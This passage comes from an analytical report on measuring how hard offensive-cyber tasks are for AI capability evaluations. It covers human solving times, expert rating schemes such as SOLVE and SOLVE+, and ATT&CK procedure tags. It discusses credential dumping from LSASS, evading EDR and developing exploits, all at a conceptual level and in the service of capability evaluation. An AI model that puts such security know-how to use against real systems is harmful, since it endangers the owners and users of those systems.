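Peters's 6-minute horizon and the 11-minute boundary in the 2024 Cybench results both lie inside the flat range. If difficulty is equally flat for security tasks, a few extra successes could have moved Peters's estimate from 6 minutes to 15 or more. But the flat range may be somewhere else for security tasks, or may not exist. The sharp drop at 11 minutes in Cybench is some evidence against a flat range there, although first-solve times from elite teams aren't comparable with the times of METR's engineers.

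Nguyen and Fithian also looked at sets of repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. If the chance of success depended only on human time and the model's ability, and each attempt were independent, about 60% of these sets would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A model with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks may therefore solve half of them every time and the other half never. Something other than human time separates the two groups, so an evaluator learns more from adding different tasks of the same length than from repeating one task.

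The correlation between human time and AI success can also be much weaker in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the two had little correlation on tasks that involve understanding videos. So even if human time is a good measure of difficulty for software tasks, it may not be for every ATT&CK technique.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, estimating human time from model results. It fits the logistic equation to many models' successes and failures, which gives each task its own *β* and *a*. It then uses 170 METR tasks with known human times to convert difficulty (*β*) into minutes. On those tasks, *β* accounts for 81% of the variance in log human time, and each extra unit of *β* corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time.

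This strong fit is compatible with the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found. METR's tasks run from seconds to many hours, and a straight line can fit well over that whole span but badly between 2 and 30 minutes.

Liu and colleagues then estimated times for Cybench tasks and compared them with the first-solve times. The estimate was between half and double the recorded time for 92.3% of the tasks, but the *R*² was only 0.45. These results suggest that most of the tasks had fairly similar first-solve times, because estimates that close would have produced a much higher *R*² if the times had ranged evenly from minutes to a day. So the test shows that BRIDGE puts many tasks in roughly the right range, but it is weaker evidence that BRIDGE can rank them.

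The comparison also leaves out tasks that no model solved, because the method can't estimate their difficulty reliably. Like first-solve times, BRIDGE therefore has a gap at the top of the difficulty scale.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate the times from the task descriptions. Both models ranked the Cybench tasks in roughly the right order but consistently gave longer times than the competition records. This may be partly because the records show the fastest team's time, and an ordinary expert should take longer.

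BRIDGE saves money when evaluators want to express benchmark results in hours. It can't show whether a task is harder for people than for models, because it estimates human times from the models' results. For example, it would estimate a short human time for a task that models solve easily only because they saw the documentation in training. A large gap between its estimate and a measured human time could still help evaluators find such tasks, or faulty records such as the 41.6 hours for bear4.

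### Timing several tasks under one technique

Cybench groups its tasks into six competition categories and Peters groups his by benchmark, so neither gives solving times by ATT&CK technique. Relabelling Cybench's tasks by technique wouldn't help much, since 16 of the 40 involve cryptography and only two involve exploiting a compiled program. To measure how much difficulty varies within T1190 or T1003.001, evaluators will probably have to time people on tasks made for the purpose.

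The tasks should differ in one known way. For T1190, the evaluator could take three flaws and prepare three versions of the task for each, one with a working exploit, one with a short description of the flaw and one with only the target. For T1003.001, the evaluator could use the same Windows computer each time and change only its EDR (none, alerting or blocking).

Nobody should attempt two versions of the same flaw, because whatever a person learns from the first will make the second easier. The evaluator can divide the participants into three groups and rotate the versions:

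| Group | Flaw A | Flaw B | Flaw C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working exploit | Description | Target only |
| 2 | Description | Target only | Working exploit |
| 3 | Target only | Working exploit | Description |

Every participant then works once with each amount of information, so a group of unusually fast people can't make one version look easier across all three flaws.

Participants should know the field but not the target, which is the standard METR uses. They should work alone, with the same instructions, tools and success criterion as the model. The evaluator also has to decide whether participants can use AI tools. If they can, the result partly measures those tools and will go out of date when the tools improve.

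The clock should start when a participant opens the task and stop during breaks. The evaluator should record working time and waiting time separately, so that an hour spent waiting for password guessing to finish isn't counted as an hour of analysis. For the credential tasks, the evaluator should also record any alerts, because the quickest way to steal credentials may be the easiest to detect.

Some participants will fail, and leaving them out makes a task look easier than it is. Suppose four people try a task with a four-hour limit. Three solve it in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, and the fourth is still working when time runs out. The geometric mean of the three successes (the cube root of their product) is 60 minutes. Counting the failure as "more than 240 minutes" gives a median of 75 minutes for all four. With more failures the difference would be larger, and if most people failed, the median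 would be "more than four hours".

The share of people who succeed is also worth reporting. Two tasks may each take an hour for those who can do them, even though nine in ten professionals can do one and only two in ten can do the other. Solving time also leaves out earlier years of training, and the need for that training may stop most attackers.

Timing four people per task gives only a rough estimate of how long it takes. If individual times typically differ from the average by a factor of two, the average of four people has a margin of error of about a factor of two in each direction, so a measured 20 minutes could be 10 to 40. That is precise enough to distinguish a ten-minute task from a four-hour one but not a 20-minute task from a 30-minute one, so tasks with similar times should share a difficulty level.

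The evaluator can then check whether models also fail more often on the tasks that take people longer. If a model reliably solves a two-hour task but always fails a 20-minute one under the same technique, human completion time leaves out something that makes tasks easier or harder for the model. The training data may include a published solution to the longer task, or the model may misread an error message in the shorter one that a person would understand.

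The main obstacle is the amount of expert time required. Timing four people on each of nine task versions takes 36 sessions. At an average of two hours per session, that is 72 hours of expert time for one technique. Doing the same for all 227 enterprise techniques would take over 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. Evaluators can time people on a few important techniques, but they will need a measure that takes less expert time for the rest.

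## Measuring difficulty by expert rating

Expert rating is faster than timing people, because a specialist can judge a task's difficulty by studying it and its solution, without waiting for anyone to solve it. The rating may be a single word, such as "hard", or a score calculated from answers to a dozen questions. Either way, the rater has to imagine a solver, and two raters who imagine different people will rate the task differently.

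### Easy, medium and hard

Google DeepMind sorted its 50 challenges from 2025 into four difficulty tiers. Experts chose each challenge's tier by judgement and by comparison with public tasks. DeepMind has published two slightly different counts of the challenges Gemini 2.0 Flash solved.

| Tier | What the challenges require | Challenges | Solved (one count) | Solved (other count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
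| Strawman | Following simple instructions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting common flaws in new settings | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining exploits | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| Hard | Several different insights and a difficult implementation | 12 | 0 | 1 |

DeepMind's list of solved challenges, which omits the Strawman tier, has four easy, four medium and one hard. This matches the second count, so that count is probably correct. In both counts, the model solved at least half of the easy challenges and very few of the others.

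These results are now out of date. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its next generation of models, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6 out of 12 on hard challenges, which are probably the same twelve.

The list of solved challenges also includes one action that appears in all three tiers: searching a large file system for a hidden string without triggering a detector. The experts rated this easy when the detector only watched running programs and the model could see how it worked. They rated it medium if the model couldn't see how the detector worked, or if the target had an EDR product instead, and hard if the target had an EDR product that the model couldn't inspect. The model succeeded in 50% of attempts at the easy version, 5% and 10% at the two medium versions, and 10% at the hard one. The experts were right that the easy version was much easier, but the results don't separate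 medium from hard, because with success rates this low, one or two chance successes could change the order.

Another rating matched the results less well. The model succeeded in 66% of attempts at a challenge rated medium, which involved finding and exploiting a published flaw in a small web server. On the four challenges rated easy that it solved, it succeeded in only 40% to 50% of attempts. The model may have known about the published flaw from its training data, an advantage that a rater who pictured a human solver would not have considered.

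Tiers can also be too far apart to be useful. Google tested the Gemini 2.5 models on three older sets of challenges as well, treating one set as easy, one as medium and one as hard. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the first two had become too easy and the third was still too difficult, so the three sets showed little about how the new models compared with earlier ones.

### Tiers based on experience

UK AISI defines its difficulty levels by who could solve the task. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), a report on their joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, describes a scale from level 0, for no security skills, to level 6, for a well-resourced nation state. Level 1 is a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer who knows little about security. Level 2 is an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience, level 3 is a practitioner with three to ten years, and level 4 is an expert. Only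 two of UK AISI's 47 tasks reached level 4, and none reached level 5 or 6.

The people who created or adapted a task proposed its rating, and a researcher at AISI then adjusted the ratings to keep them consistent. For 15 tasks from a public competition, the reviewers could also see how the competitors had performed.

AISI rated each task separately in every area of skill it tested. One task, breaking out of a restricted part of a Linux system, was rated level 2 for exploiting vulnerabilities and for knowledge of operating systems, but level 1 for network operations. Separate ratings are more informative than a single "apprentice" label, but they don't show which skill a model lacked when it failed. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledge this problem and reduce it partly by including tasks that test only one skill.

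The raters' order of difficulty doesn't always match the models' results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved "trading game", a level 3 task, but succeeded in only 10% of attempts at "my first pwnie", a level 1 task. This shows that a model can fail at tasks rated easier than ones it has solved, though one mismatch doesn't invalidate the scale.

The definitions have also changed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes the apprentice level as less than one year of experience and the expert level as more than ten. "Apprentice level" can therefore mean quite different amounts of experience, depending on the publication.

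Models have moved up the tiers quickly. According to UK AISI, the best models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about half by late 2025. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level.

These figures come from different models with different token budgets, so they can't be put on one curve to show that expert tasks have become easier for models than apprentice tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on practitioner and expert tasks, but only 2.5 million on the two lower tiers. AISI also notes that even its expert-level CTF tasks test particular skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may need dozens of steps across many computers.

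AISI has timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite of short, self-contained challenges, and uses estimates for the others. It considers measured human times a more objective guide to difficulty than the alternatives, but has few of them for its longest tasks.

### How SOLVE builds a score

Irregular developed SOLVE to make expert ratings more comparable. The name stands for Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes a set of questions that a rater answers about a task, and a formula that turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The questions belong to four components:

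| Component | What the rater considers |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | How readable and complex the code is, how much there is, and how much of it an attacker can reach |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaws are, how many types there are, and whether each sits in one function or depends on several programs or machines |
| Exploit development | How complicated the exploit is, how many methods it combines, and how hard it is to deliver to the target |
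| Expert knowledge | How much specialist knowledge the task needs, for example of cryptography |

Each component receives a score from 0 to 10. A "smooth maximum" formula combines these scores into a total that stays close to the highest one. Irregular treats totals below 4 as easy, suitable for a newcomer to security research. Totals from 4 to 6.9 are medium, for an experienced researcher, and those from 7 to 8.9 are hard, for an expert. A task that scores 9 or more usually requires the best researchers in the field.

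A SOLVE score applies to a whole task, including its hints, source code and protections. If an evaluator removes a hint or turns on a stack canary, the rater should score the task again. Tasks that share the label T1190 can therefore get different scores, as long as the raters know what the model will receive.

Evaluators can then work out the highest level of difficulty a model can handle. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends plotting the success rate at each difficulty and finding where it falls to a chosen threshold, such as 10%. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of attempts at level 3, 50% at level 5 and 6% at level 7. With a 10% threshold, its capability level is just under 7, but with a 50% threshold it is 5. That difference moves the model from the medium band almost to the hard one, so readers need to know the threshold as well as the level.

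### The check against a competition

Irregular tested SOLVE on DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. Irregular scored 16 challenges from the first round and compared the scores with three other measures of difficulty. The figures are *R*² values, the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for.

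| Measure compared with the SOLVE score | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Difficulty stated by the challenge's authors | 0.79 |
| Number of teams that solved it (log scale) | 0.83 |
| First-solve time (log scale) | 0.72 |

These relationships are strong. The two competition measures had an *R*² of 0.88 with each other, so no rating could be expected to do much better than SOLVE did. First-solve time has faults, such as including hours when a team was working on something else, which may be why SOLVE matched it less closely.

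But 16 challenges are too few for precise conclusions. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.57 to 0.94 for the number of teams and from 0.37 to 0.90 for first-solve time. These intervals overlap so much that the data can't show which of the two SOLVE predicts better.

Irregular chose the challenges to cover a wide range of difficulty rather than sampling at random. This tends to produce a high *R*², because almost any sensible rating will separate a beginner's exercise from a problem that no team solved. Distinguishing a 5 from a 6 is much harder, and the check gives little evidence that SOLVE scores are that precise. Irregular also names three challenges whose scores were clearly too high or too low. One cause was that SOLVE doesn't yet properly cover reverse-engineering challenges, in which people work out what a program does, so the raters set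 their vulnerability discovery score to zero.

The check also doesn't show that SOLVE is more accurate than the simple labels it is meant to improve on. Irregular says SOLVE's predictions are comparable to the authors' own ratings, but that SOLVE has the advantage of showing where the difficulty lies. Two challenges might both score 6, one because the code is long and obscure and the other because the exploit is complicated. An evaluator could use that information to explain why a model solved only one.

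All the evidence comes from human competitors. Irregular says it is unclear, even in theory, whether tasks are similarly difficult for people and models, and expects that their difficulty for each may diverge in future.

### Flaws that SOLVE can't rate

A CVE alone doesn't give enough information for a SOLVE rating. Irregular's example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use for encryption. A rater would first need to know what the solver is attacking, what information they have and what counts as success. Reading a secret from a prepared server is a very different task from looking for any flaw in OpenSSL, although both could involve Heartbleed.

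An evaluator therefore can't give each CVE one difficulty score and reuse it across tests, even though many exploitation benchmarks draw on public CVEs. The scores would ignore the differences in information and protection that make T1190 tasks vary so much in difficulty.

SOLVE also can't rate a search for a zero-day that the rater doesn't know about, because judging how hard a flaw is to find requires knowing what it is. An evaluator can rate a task in which a known flaw is hidden from the model, but not a search for unknown flaws in the current version of a browser. This limitation matters because many AI developers have set thresholds for extra safeguards around the ability to find unknown flaws.

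A rater could rate a zero-day's difficulty after a model finds it, but the rating would be less reliable, because a flaw can look obvious once someone has pointed to the faulty line of code. The sample would also include only flaws that models managed to find, so it would probably leave out the hardest.

The current version of SOLVE is also limited to tasks in which the solver can examine the code, as source or as a compiled program. It excludes websites that the solver can study only by visiting them, although many real T1190 attacks start that way. It also excludes simulated network attacks, so it has no score for stealing credentials from a monitored computer.

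### From single tasks to whole attacks

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* (2026) expands the older system to cover whole attacks. It keeps vulnerability research and exploit development and adds four capabilities: intelligence gathering, operational security (mainly staying undetected), social engineering (deceiving people), and planning and coordination. The evaluator divides an attack into steps and scores each step on every capability except planning and coordination, which receives one score for the whole attack.

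The capabilities are divided into 21 smaller parts in all, and a table describes what each score means. One part of intelligence gathering measures how widely the solver has to search. Reading a configuration file in a known location scores 1, while looking through shared folders, scheduled tasks and settings on a computer to find stored credentials scores 3. An evaluator could label both tasks T1552.001, Credentials in Files, so the scores can show a difference that the technique number leaves out.

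The score for one step is

*S* = ln(Σ exp(*c*ᵢ) − (*n* − 1))

where *c*ᵢ is the score for capability *i*, *n* is the number of capabilities (five, since planning is separate) and ln is the natural logarithm. A capability that a step doesn't need scores 0, and exp(0) is 1. Subtracting *n* − 1 stops these unused capabilities from raising the total.

Consider two invented tasks with the label T1190. The first gives the model a nearly finished exploit to repair. It scores 3 for exploit development and 0 for everything else, so the total is ln(20.1 + 4 − 4), or 3.0. In the second, the model has to find a flaw that the evaluator knows about but hasn't described, write an exploit for it and avoid a basic monitoring system. It scores 7 for vulnerability research, 6 for exploit development and 2 for operational security:

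ln(1,096.6 + 403.4 + 7.4 + 2 − 4) = ln(1,505.4) = 7.3

By Irregular's bands, a newcomer could do the first task and the second needs an expert.

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step attack scenario from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, based on APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Step 7, in which the attacker collects data and sends it out of the network, scores 3.0. Step 9, in which the attacker collects data on a second computer, scores 0.8. A report organised by ATT&CK's tactics could count both steps under Collection.

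The scores also have different causes. Most of the difficulty in step 7 comes from reaching the data, and stealth adds almost nothing. In step 9 the technical work is simple, and most of the small score comes from staying hidden. The comparison is imperfect because step 7 includes sending the data out as well as collecting it, but it shows how much steps under the same tactic label can differ within one attack.

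### Whether the hardest part decides the difficulty

Both versions of SOLVE assume that the hardest part of a task largely determines how hard the whole task is. In the second T1190 example, the total of 7.3 is only slightly above the 7 for vulnerability research. If the model didn't have to write an exploit, the total would still be 7.0.

This is reasonable if people who can do the hardest part can almost always do the rest. A researcher who can find a subtle flaw in a large program can probably also deal with a basic monitoring system. US AISI and UK AISI observe that a model's skills usually correlate across tasks, which is some evidence that the same holds for models.

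But Irregular acknowledges that a model may be good at one part of a narrow skill and poor at another. In the compiled-program tests by Wijayadi and colleagues, two systems were nearly equal at triggering flaws but far apart at exploiting them. For systems with such uneven skills, an easier component can determine the result.

Several moderately hard parts can also make a task harder than any one of them would, because a model has to complete them all. If three parts each scored 5, the formula would give a total of 6.1, which is 1.1 points more than for one part alone. Whether 1.1 points is the right increase depends on how quickly the success rate falls as the score rises. An evaluator could test this by checking whether tasks with one demanding part have similar success rates to tasks with several when their totals are equal.

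The formula is most doubtful for stealth. Raising the operational security score from 2 to 5 in the second T1190 example increases the total only from 7.3 to 7.4. Yet if an alert ends the attempt, a model that finds the flaw and writes the exploit still fails if it triggers one. The formula handles stealth better in credential theft, because the theft itself may be easy. A T1003.001 task might score 1 on an unprotected computer, and 6 if the model also had to avoid a well-configured EDR product that warranted a 6 for operational security.

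On an undefended computer, SOLVE+ could also give similar scores to a T1003.001 task that allows the model to use Mimikatz and one that requires it to write a replacement, although the second could take far longer. This is because Irregular doesn't count malware development as a separate capability, reasoning that it is mostly ordinary software engineering combined with skills that SOLVE+ already scores.

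The formula can rate a chain of easy steps as medium difficulty. Ten steps that each score 3.0 have a combined score of 5.3, before the evaluator adds up to two points for planning. In the APT29 example, every step is in the easy band, with the hardest at 3.4, but the whole scenario scores 5.4, which is medium. That seems sensible, since a long attack gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake. But it also means a medium score could describe ten simple steps or one moderately difficult exploit. An early version of Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* warned that the single score may mislead and recommended looking at the separate capability scores.

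### Who gives the rating

Irregular says different experts may give the same vulnerability different SOLVE scores, but its announcements of SOLVE and SOLVE+ don't report how often or by how much. The reference tables should reduce this disagreement, because raters are more likely to agree on whether a vulnerability fits a described level than on whether it is "hard".

A one-point disagreement between raters can change a task's difficulty level. If another rater gave the second T1190 task a 6 for vulnerability research instead of a 7, the total would fall from 7.3 to 6.7, and the task would move from hard to medium. A larger disagreement about operational security, such as a 4 instead of a 2, would leave the total at 7.3. Raters therefore need to agree most closely on each task's hardest component.

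To measure agreement, an evaluator could have two experts score the same tasks separately and publish the typical difference. At AISI and Irregular, a second expert reviews the first one's score, which can catch mistakes. But a reviewer who has seen a score of 7 is less likely to suggest a 4, so agreement after a review doesn't show that the two experts would have chosen the same score independently.

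At Irregular, the people who write an evaluation also score its difficulty, and a colleague reviews the scores. A SOLVE rater needs to understand the flaws and the intended solution in detail. The writers already do, while an outsider would have to study each task first. But because the writers know the answer, they may forget how difficult it was to see.

Raters may also have an interest in the result. A company that builds tests can benefit if its tasks look demanding. An AI developer that rates its own tests may benefit from low ratings, because a model that has solved only "medium" tasks may stay below a threshold for extra safeguards. The same developer might prefer high ratings when it advertises the model's skill. These incentives are a good reason to have outsiders rate at least a sample of the tasks, though they don't show that anyone has distorted a rating.

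Irregular requires authors to score an evaluation's difficulty before they test any AI system on it. This is a useful safeguard, because a rater who knows that a model solved a task in four minutes may decide that the task was never very hard. If raters lowered the score of every task that models solved, the hard tier would always contain only tasks that models had failed, and models would never appear to improve.

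### Ratings that age

When a task is rated by the kind of person who could solve it, the rating also depends on the tools that person has. RAND, an American research organisation, studied this indirectly by giving novices and more technical users a set of CTF tasks, eight hours and the best chatbots available in August 2025. Participants almost never solved the harder tasks, and RAND found no statistically significant benefit from AI help.

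In 2026, RAND tried the same tasks with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each task in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process stopped responding. RAND concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these tasks.

That conclusion is plausible, but the second experiment didn't test it directly. RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves, and a real novice might have trouble installing it or noticing that it had stopped. The comparison also changed two things at once, since the 2026 models were newer and could run commands themselves, whereas the 2025 participants had to act on a chatbot's advice. In at least one case, a model also built on progress that another model had already made on the target, which saved time and money.

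Even with these reservations, a rater who judged one of the harder tasks beyond a novice in 2025 would probably need to change that rating if novices can now use agents. A rating that refers to people working without AI can stay the same. SOLVE+ scores difficulty for people, and Irregular suggests that the scores can therefore show how much a model adds to its user's abilities. A novice whose model completes an expert-level step can do something that previously required an expert.

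Each rating should include its date and the tools the rater assumed the person attempting the task would have. An evaluator who reuses an old T1190 task should also check whether anyone has published an exploit since the original rating, and rate the task again if the solver could now find that exploit.

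## Tagging tasks by procedure and test conditions

A tag is a short label that an evaluator attaches to a task to describe, for example, the procedure it requires or the security software on the target. Tags don't measure difficulty, but they help an evaluator find tasks that have more in common than a technique number. They take little work to add because the task's designer already knows most of what they record.

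Procedure seems a natural first tag, since it is the level just below the sub-technique. Unfortunately, practitioners don't agree on what a procedure is.

### What counts as a procedure

Some practitioners use "procedure" to mean a tool, some an exact command, and others a series of steps. In SpecterOps' *Part 6* (2022), an essay published by a security company, Jared Atkinson traces the confusion to the usual three-part vocabulary of tactics, techniques and procedures. The first two terms have fairly clear meanings in ATT&CK, so "procedure" has to cover everything below them. Atkinson divides an attack into six layers instead:

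| Layer | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The attacker's aim | Credential Access |
| Technique | A method of achieving it | OS Credential Dumping |
| Sub-technique | A more specific form of the method | LSASS Memory |
| Procedure | A sequence of operations | Find the LSASS process, open it, read its memory |
| Operation | A single action on the system | Read a process's memory |
| Function | A routine in Windows that performs the operation | One of several routines that read memory |

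He defines a procedure as "a sequence of operations that, when combined, implement a technique or sub-technique". By this definition, a tool carries out a procedure but isn't one. Two programs that find LSASS, open it and read its memory follow the same procedure, even if different people wrote them years apart.

Atkinson mapped the operations that can lead to credentials in LSASS memory and found four different sequences, so he counts four procedures for T1003.001. Counting each tool as a procedure would give many more. His count could change if another researcher divided the operations more finely or discovered a new sequence.

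The definition affects how an evaluator interprets a model's behaviour. If EDR blocks one tool and the model tries a second, the second may perform the same operations in the same order. In that case, an evaluator who counts tools would conclude that the model adapted, while one who uses Atkinson's definition would conclude that it repeated the same procedure.

### MITRE's Implementation Catalog

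In September 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense announced a catalogue based on a similar idea. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) calls the catalogue's basic unit an implementation, meaning a behaviourally distinct way of executing a technique. An implementation is more specific than a technique but omits details such as which tool or command a particular group used.

The team built the catalogue by combining ATT&CK's descriptions and examples with Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that defenders run to check whether they would notice a technique. A language model broke this material into steps and recorded how each step interacts with the operating system. The team also created a standard vocabulary for describing these interactions across techniques.

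The catalogue is meant to measure how much of a technique a company's detection rules can detect. In Feffer's example, a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two of them, so the company has 2/8 implementation coverage. The same company might mark the whole technique green on the coloured charts that security teams often use to show coverage.

The fraction depends on the catalogue as well as the rules. If MITRE adds two implementations, 2/8 becomes 2/10 even though the company's rules are no worse. The language model could also change the total by splitting one behaviour into two or merging two into one, and Feffer doesn't report how often experts agree with its divisions. The sources are known attacks and ready-made tests, so a new way of carrying out a technique won't appear until somebody documents it.

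A companion study, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, examined 144 detection rules that use Windows Security logs and are written in Sigma, a format that works with many security products. It concluded that the depth and quality of a rule's coverage can't be judged from its ATT&CK label alone. This finding supports dividing techniques more finely when assessing defences, but the study didn't test whether finer divisions also separate easy attacks from hard ones.

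### From detecting an attack to carrying one out

Defenders warned about this problem long before the catalogue existed. *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card*, from the technology research and advisory firm Forrester, argues that detecting one instance of a technique does not show how well a defender would do against its other variations. Its example is Process Injection, which attackers can carry out in many ways. A company would have to research and test every known way before it could claim to cover even those.

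NetSPI, a security testing company, makes a similar criticism of how vendors use MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, in which security products face the same simulated attack. A vendor might claim to cover a technique when its product has detected only the one procedure the attack used for it. In SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024), Atkinson argues that a single test case can't validate a detection rule, because the rule may recognise details of the tool in the test but miss another tool that behaves the same way.

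The warning applies to attack tests in one respect, since success with one implementation doesn't show that a model can carry out the others.

But a defender who detects two of eight implementations can miss an attacker who uses any of the other six, whereas an attacker who can carry out two of the eight needs only one that works on the target. On a poorly protected network, a model with a score of 2/8 might therefore steal credentials as reliably as one with 8/8.

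The range of implementations a model can carry out matters more when the target has defences. If EDR blocks the only two a model can carry out, the model fails, while a model that can carry out all eight can try another. The fraction is therefore most useful as a sign of how well a model might recover after its first choice fails, though recovery also requires identifying why it failed and choosing an alternative that the EDR allows.

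When a test requires a particular implementation, a model that fails might still have been able to reach the same aim in another way. Most tasks let the model choose the implementation, so the evaluator has to read the logs to learn which one it used, and this may differ from the intended one. In ExploitGym, for example, models often captured the secret without using the intended flaw.

### Different behaviour, equal difficulty

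The main weakness of procedure tags is that MITRE and Atkinson designed their categories for detection. Two behaviours belong in separate categories if they leave different traces on a computer, whether or not one is harder than the other.

Feffer gives the example of a scheduled task, which makes Windows run a program at a chosen time. An attacker can create one with PowerShell, with a command-line tool, with a task definition file, or by directly changing the Registry, the Windows settings database. A defender may need different data to detect each method. For an AI model, at least three of the four are probably routine, since administrators create scheduled tasks every day and plenty of documentation explains how. A model that completed all four would have 4/4 implementation coverage but would have shown little more skill than a model that completed one.

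Implementation coverage also gives every implementation the same weight. If a technique has six routine implementations and two that need expert knowledge, a model that completes all six routine ones scores 6/8, and so does a model that completes four routine ones and both difficult ones. The second model has completed difficult implementations that the first may be unable to complete.

The categories can also group easy tasks with hard ones, because both MITRE and Atkinson leave out the choice of tool. That makes sense for a defender who wants to detect a behaviour regardless of the program behind it. But a task that allows Mimikatz would have the same procedure tag as one that requires a new program to perform the same operations, just as the two have the same ATT&CK number.

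Exploitation is even less suited to these categories. An implementation describes the attack but not the earlier search for a flaw, so a task that uses a published exploit could look identical to one that requires finding a new flaw of the same type. For these tasks, an evaluator learns much more from a tag for the information provided at the start.

A procedure tag also doesn't record the target's defences, which can make an easy theft of credentials from LSASS hard. Evaluators therefore need condition tags as well, to record what the model received and which defences the target used against it.

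The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025), part of MITRE's wider project, could help with condition tags for defences. It ranks the signals in detection rules by how hard they are for an attacker to avoid. Level 1 covers short-lived details that an attacker can easily change. Levels 2 and 3 cover behaviour tied to particular tools. Level 4 signals are core to some implementations of a technique, and level 5 signals are core to the technique or sub-technique as a whole.

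An evaluator could record the level of the rules that protect a target, because "EDR with level 1 rules" and "EDR with level 5 rules" are very different obstacles. The levels reflect an expert's judgement about signals and don't measure how often attackers get past the rules. If a vendor keeps a commercial product's rules secret, the evaluator can record only the product, version and settings.

### A record for each task

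An evaluator could combine these tags in a record with eight fields. This record draws on the sources of difficulty, Atkinson's and MITRE's work on procedures, and the methods of timing and rating tasks, but it is not a published standard.

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Technique | Every technique number that applies, with the ATT&CK version |
| Implementation | The implementation that the task requires, or "any" if the model can choose |
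| Information given | What the model knows at the start, such as a description of the flaw |
| Privileges | The access and permissions it starts with |
| Defences | The protections on the target, their settings, and whether anyone responds |
| Tools | The programs supplied, and whether the model can download or write others |
| Success criterion | The result that counts, and whether an alert means failure |
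| Difficulty estimate and source | A human time or expert rating, with who produced it, when and how |

Below are two invented T1003.001 tasks, with invented difficulty scores on SOLVE+, Irregular's rating scale:

| Field | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | T1003.001, version 19.1 | T1003.001, version 19.1 |
| Implementation | Any | Any |
| Information given | Another user is logged on | Another user is logged on |
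| Privileges | Administrator | Administrator |
| Defences | None | Named EDR product, set to block; nobody responds to alerts |
| Tools | Mimikatz, standard Windows tools, permission to write programs | Mimikatz, standard Windows tools, permission to write programs |
| Success criterion | Submit the other user's credential | Submit the other user's credential without an alert |
| Difficulty estimate and source | 1; two experts rated it separately in September 2026, assuming a person without AI help | 6; same experts, date and assumption |

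The tasks match in five of the eight fields, including technique and implementation, yet the experts rate one as very easy and the other as moderately hard. EDR may not explain the whole difference, because the record shows that Task B also has a stricter success criterion. To measure the effect of EDR alone, the evaluator would count any stolen credential as a success in both tasks and record alerts separately.

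Two T1190 tasks might differ mainly in the information field, which could read "working exploit supplied" for one and "network address only" for the other. The second task would also need T1587.004 (developing exploits) in its technique field.

The implementation that the model actually uses may change from one attempt to the next, so evaluators should record it with each run's results, not in the task record. The token budget and time limit also belong with the results if the evaluator varies them between runs.

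A blank defences field could mean that the computer had no protection or that nobody checked. Windows turns on some protections by default, depending on the version, so the evaluator should write "none" only after confirming that they were off, and "not recorded" otherwise.

### Whether people choose the same labels

A record is useful only if different people would fill it in similarly. Most of the evidence on whether they would concerns ATT&CK labels for threat reports and detection rules, not AI tasks.

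*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) compared the technique labels in Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, three commercial security products. It found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a CVE, that were named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique label. The products agreed completely on only one threat. Overall, they agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%.

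These figures overstate how much people disagree, because some labels should differ. For example, one product's rule may detect how malware enters a computer while another's detects how it sends data out. But Virkud and colleagues also found disagreements over nearly identical rules. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule for suspicious use of the same Windows network tool, and the rules differed by one command option. Elastic put the activity under Command and Control, which covers communication with a compromised computer, while Splunk put it under Exfiltration, the theft of data.

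Another case is CVE-2021-4034, a flaw in a Linux program that lets an ordinary user gain full control of the computer. Elastic and Splunk labeled it T1068, Exploitation for Privilege Escalation, which is one of the techniques that evaluators use for exploitation tasks. Carbon Black labeled it T1548, Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism, which covers misuse of features that grant higher permissions. Virkud and colleagues consider both labels valid. If two evaluators testing AI built the same task around this flaw, one could report a success under T1068 and the other could report it under T1548 instead.

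Labels can vary within one company too. Carbon Black had two rules to detect programs started by LSASS. Any event that triggered the narrower rule would also trigger the broader one, but only the broader rule had the OS Credential Dumping label.

A MITRE staff member told Virkud and colleagues that this variety may not be a problem and could even be positive. The researchers agree that it is unlikely to cause problems for experienced analysts who use the labels to explain an attack. They object to using the labels to measure security, because two products can then appear to cover different techniques when they detect the same thing. The same objection applies to a table of AI success rates by technique.

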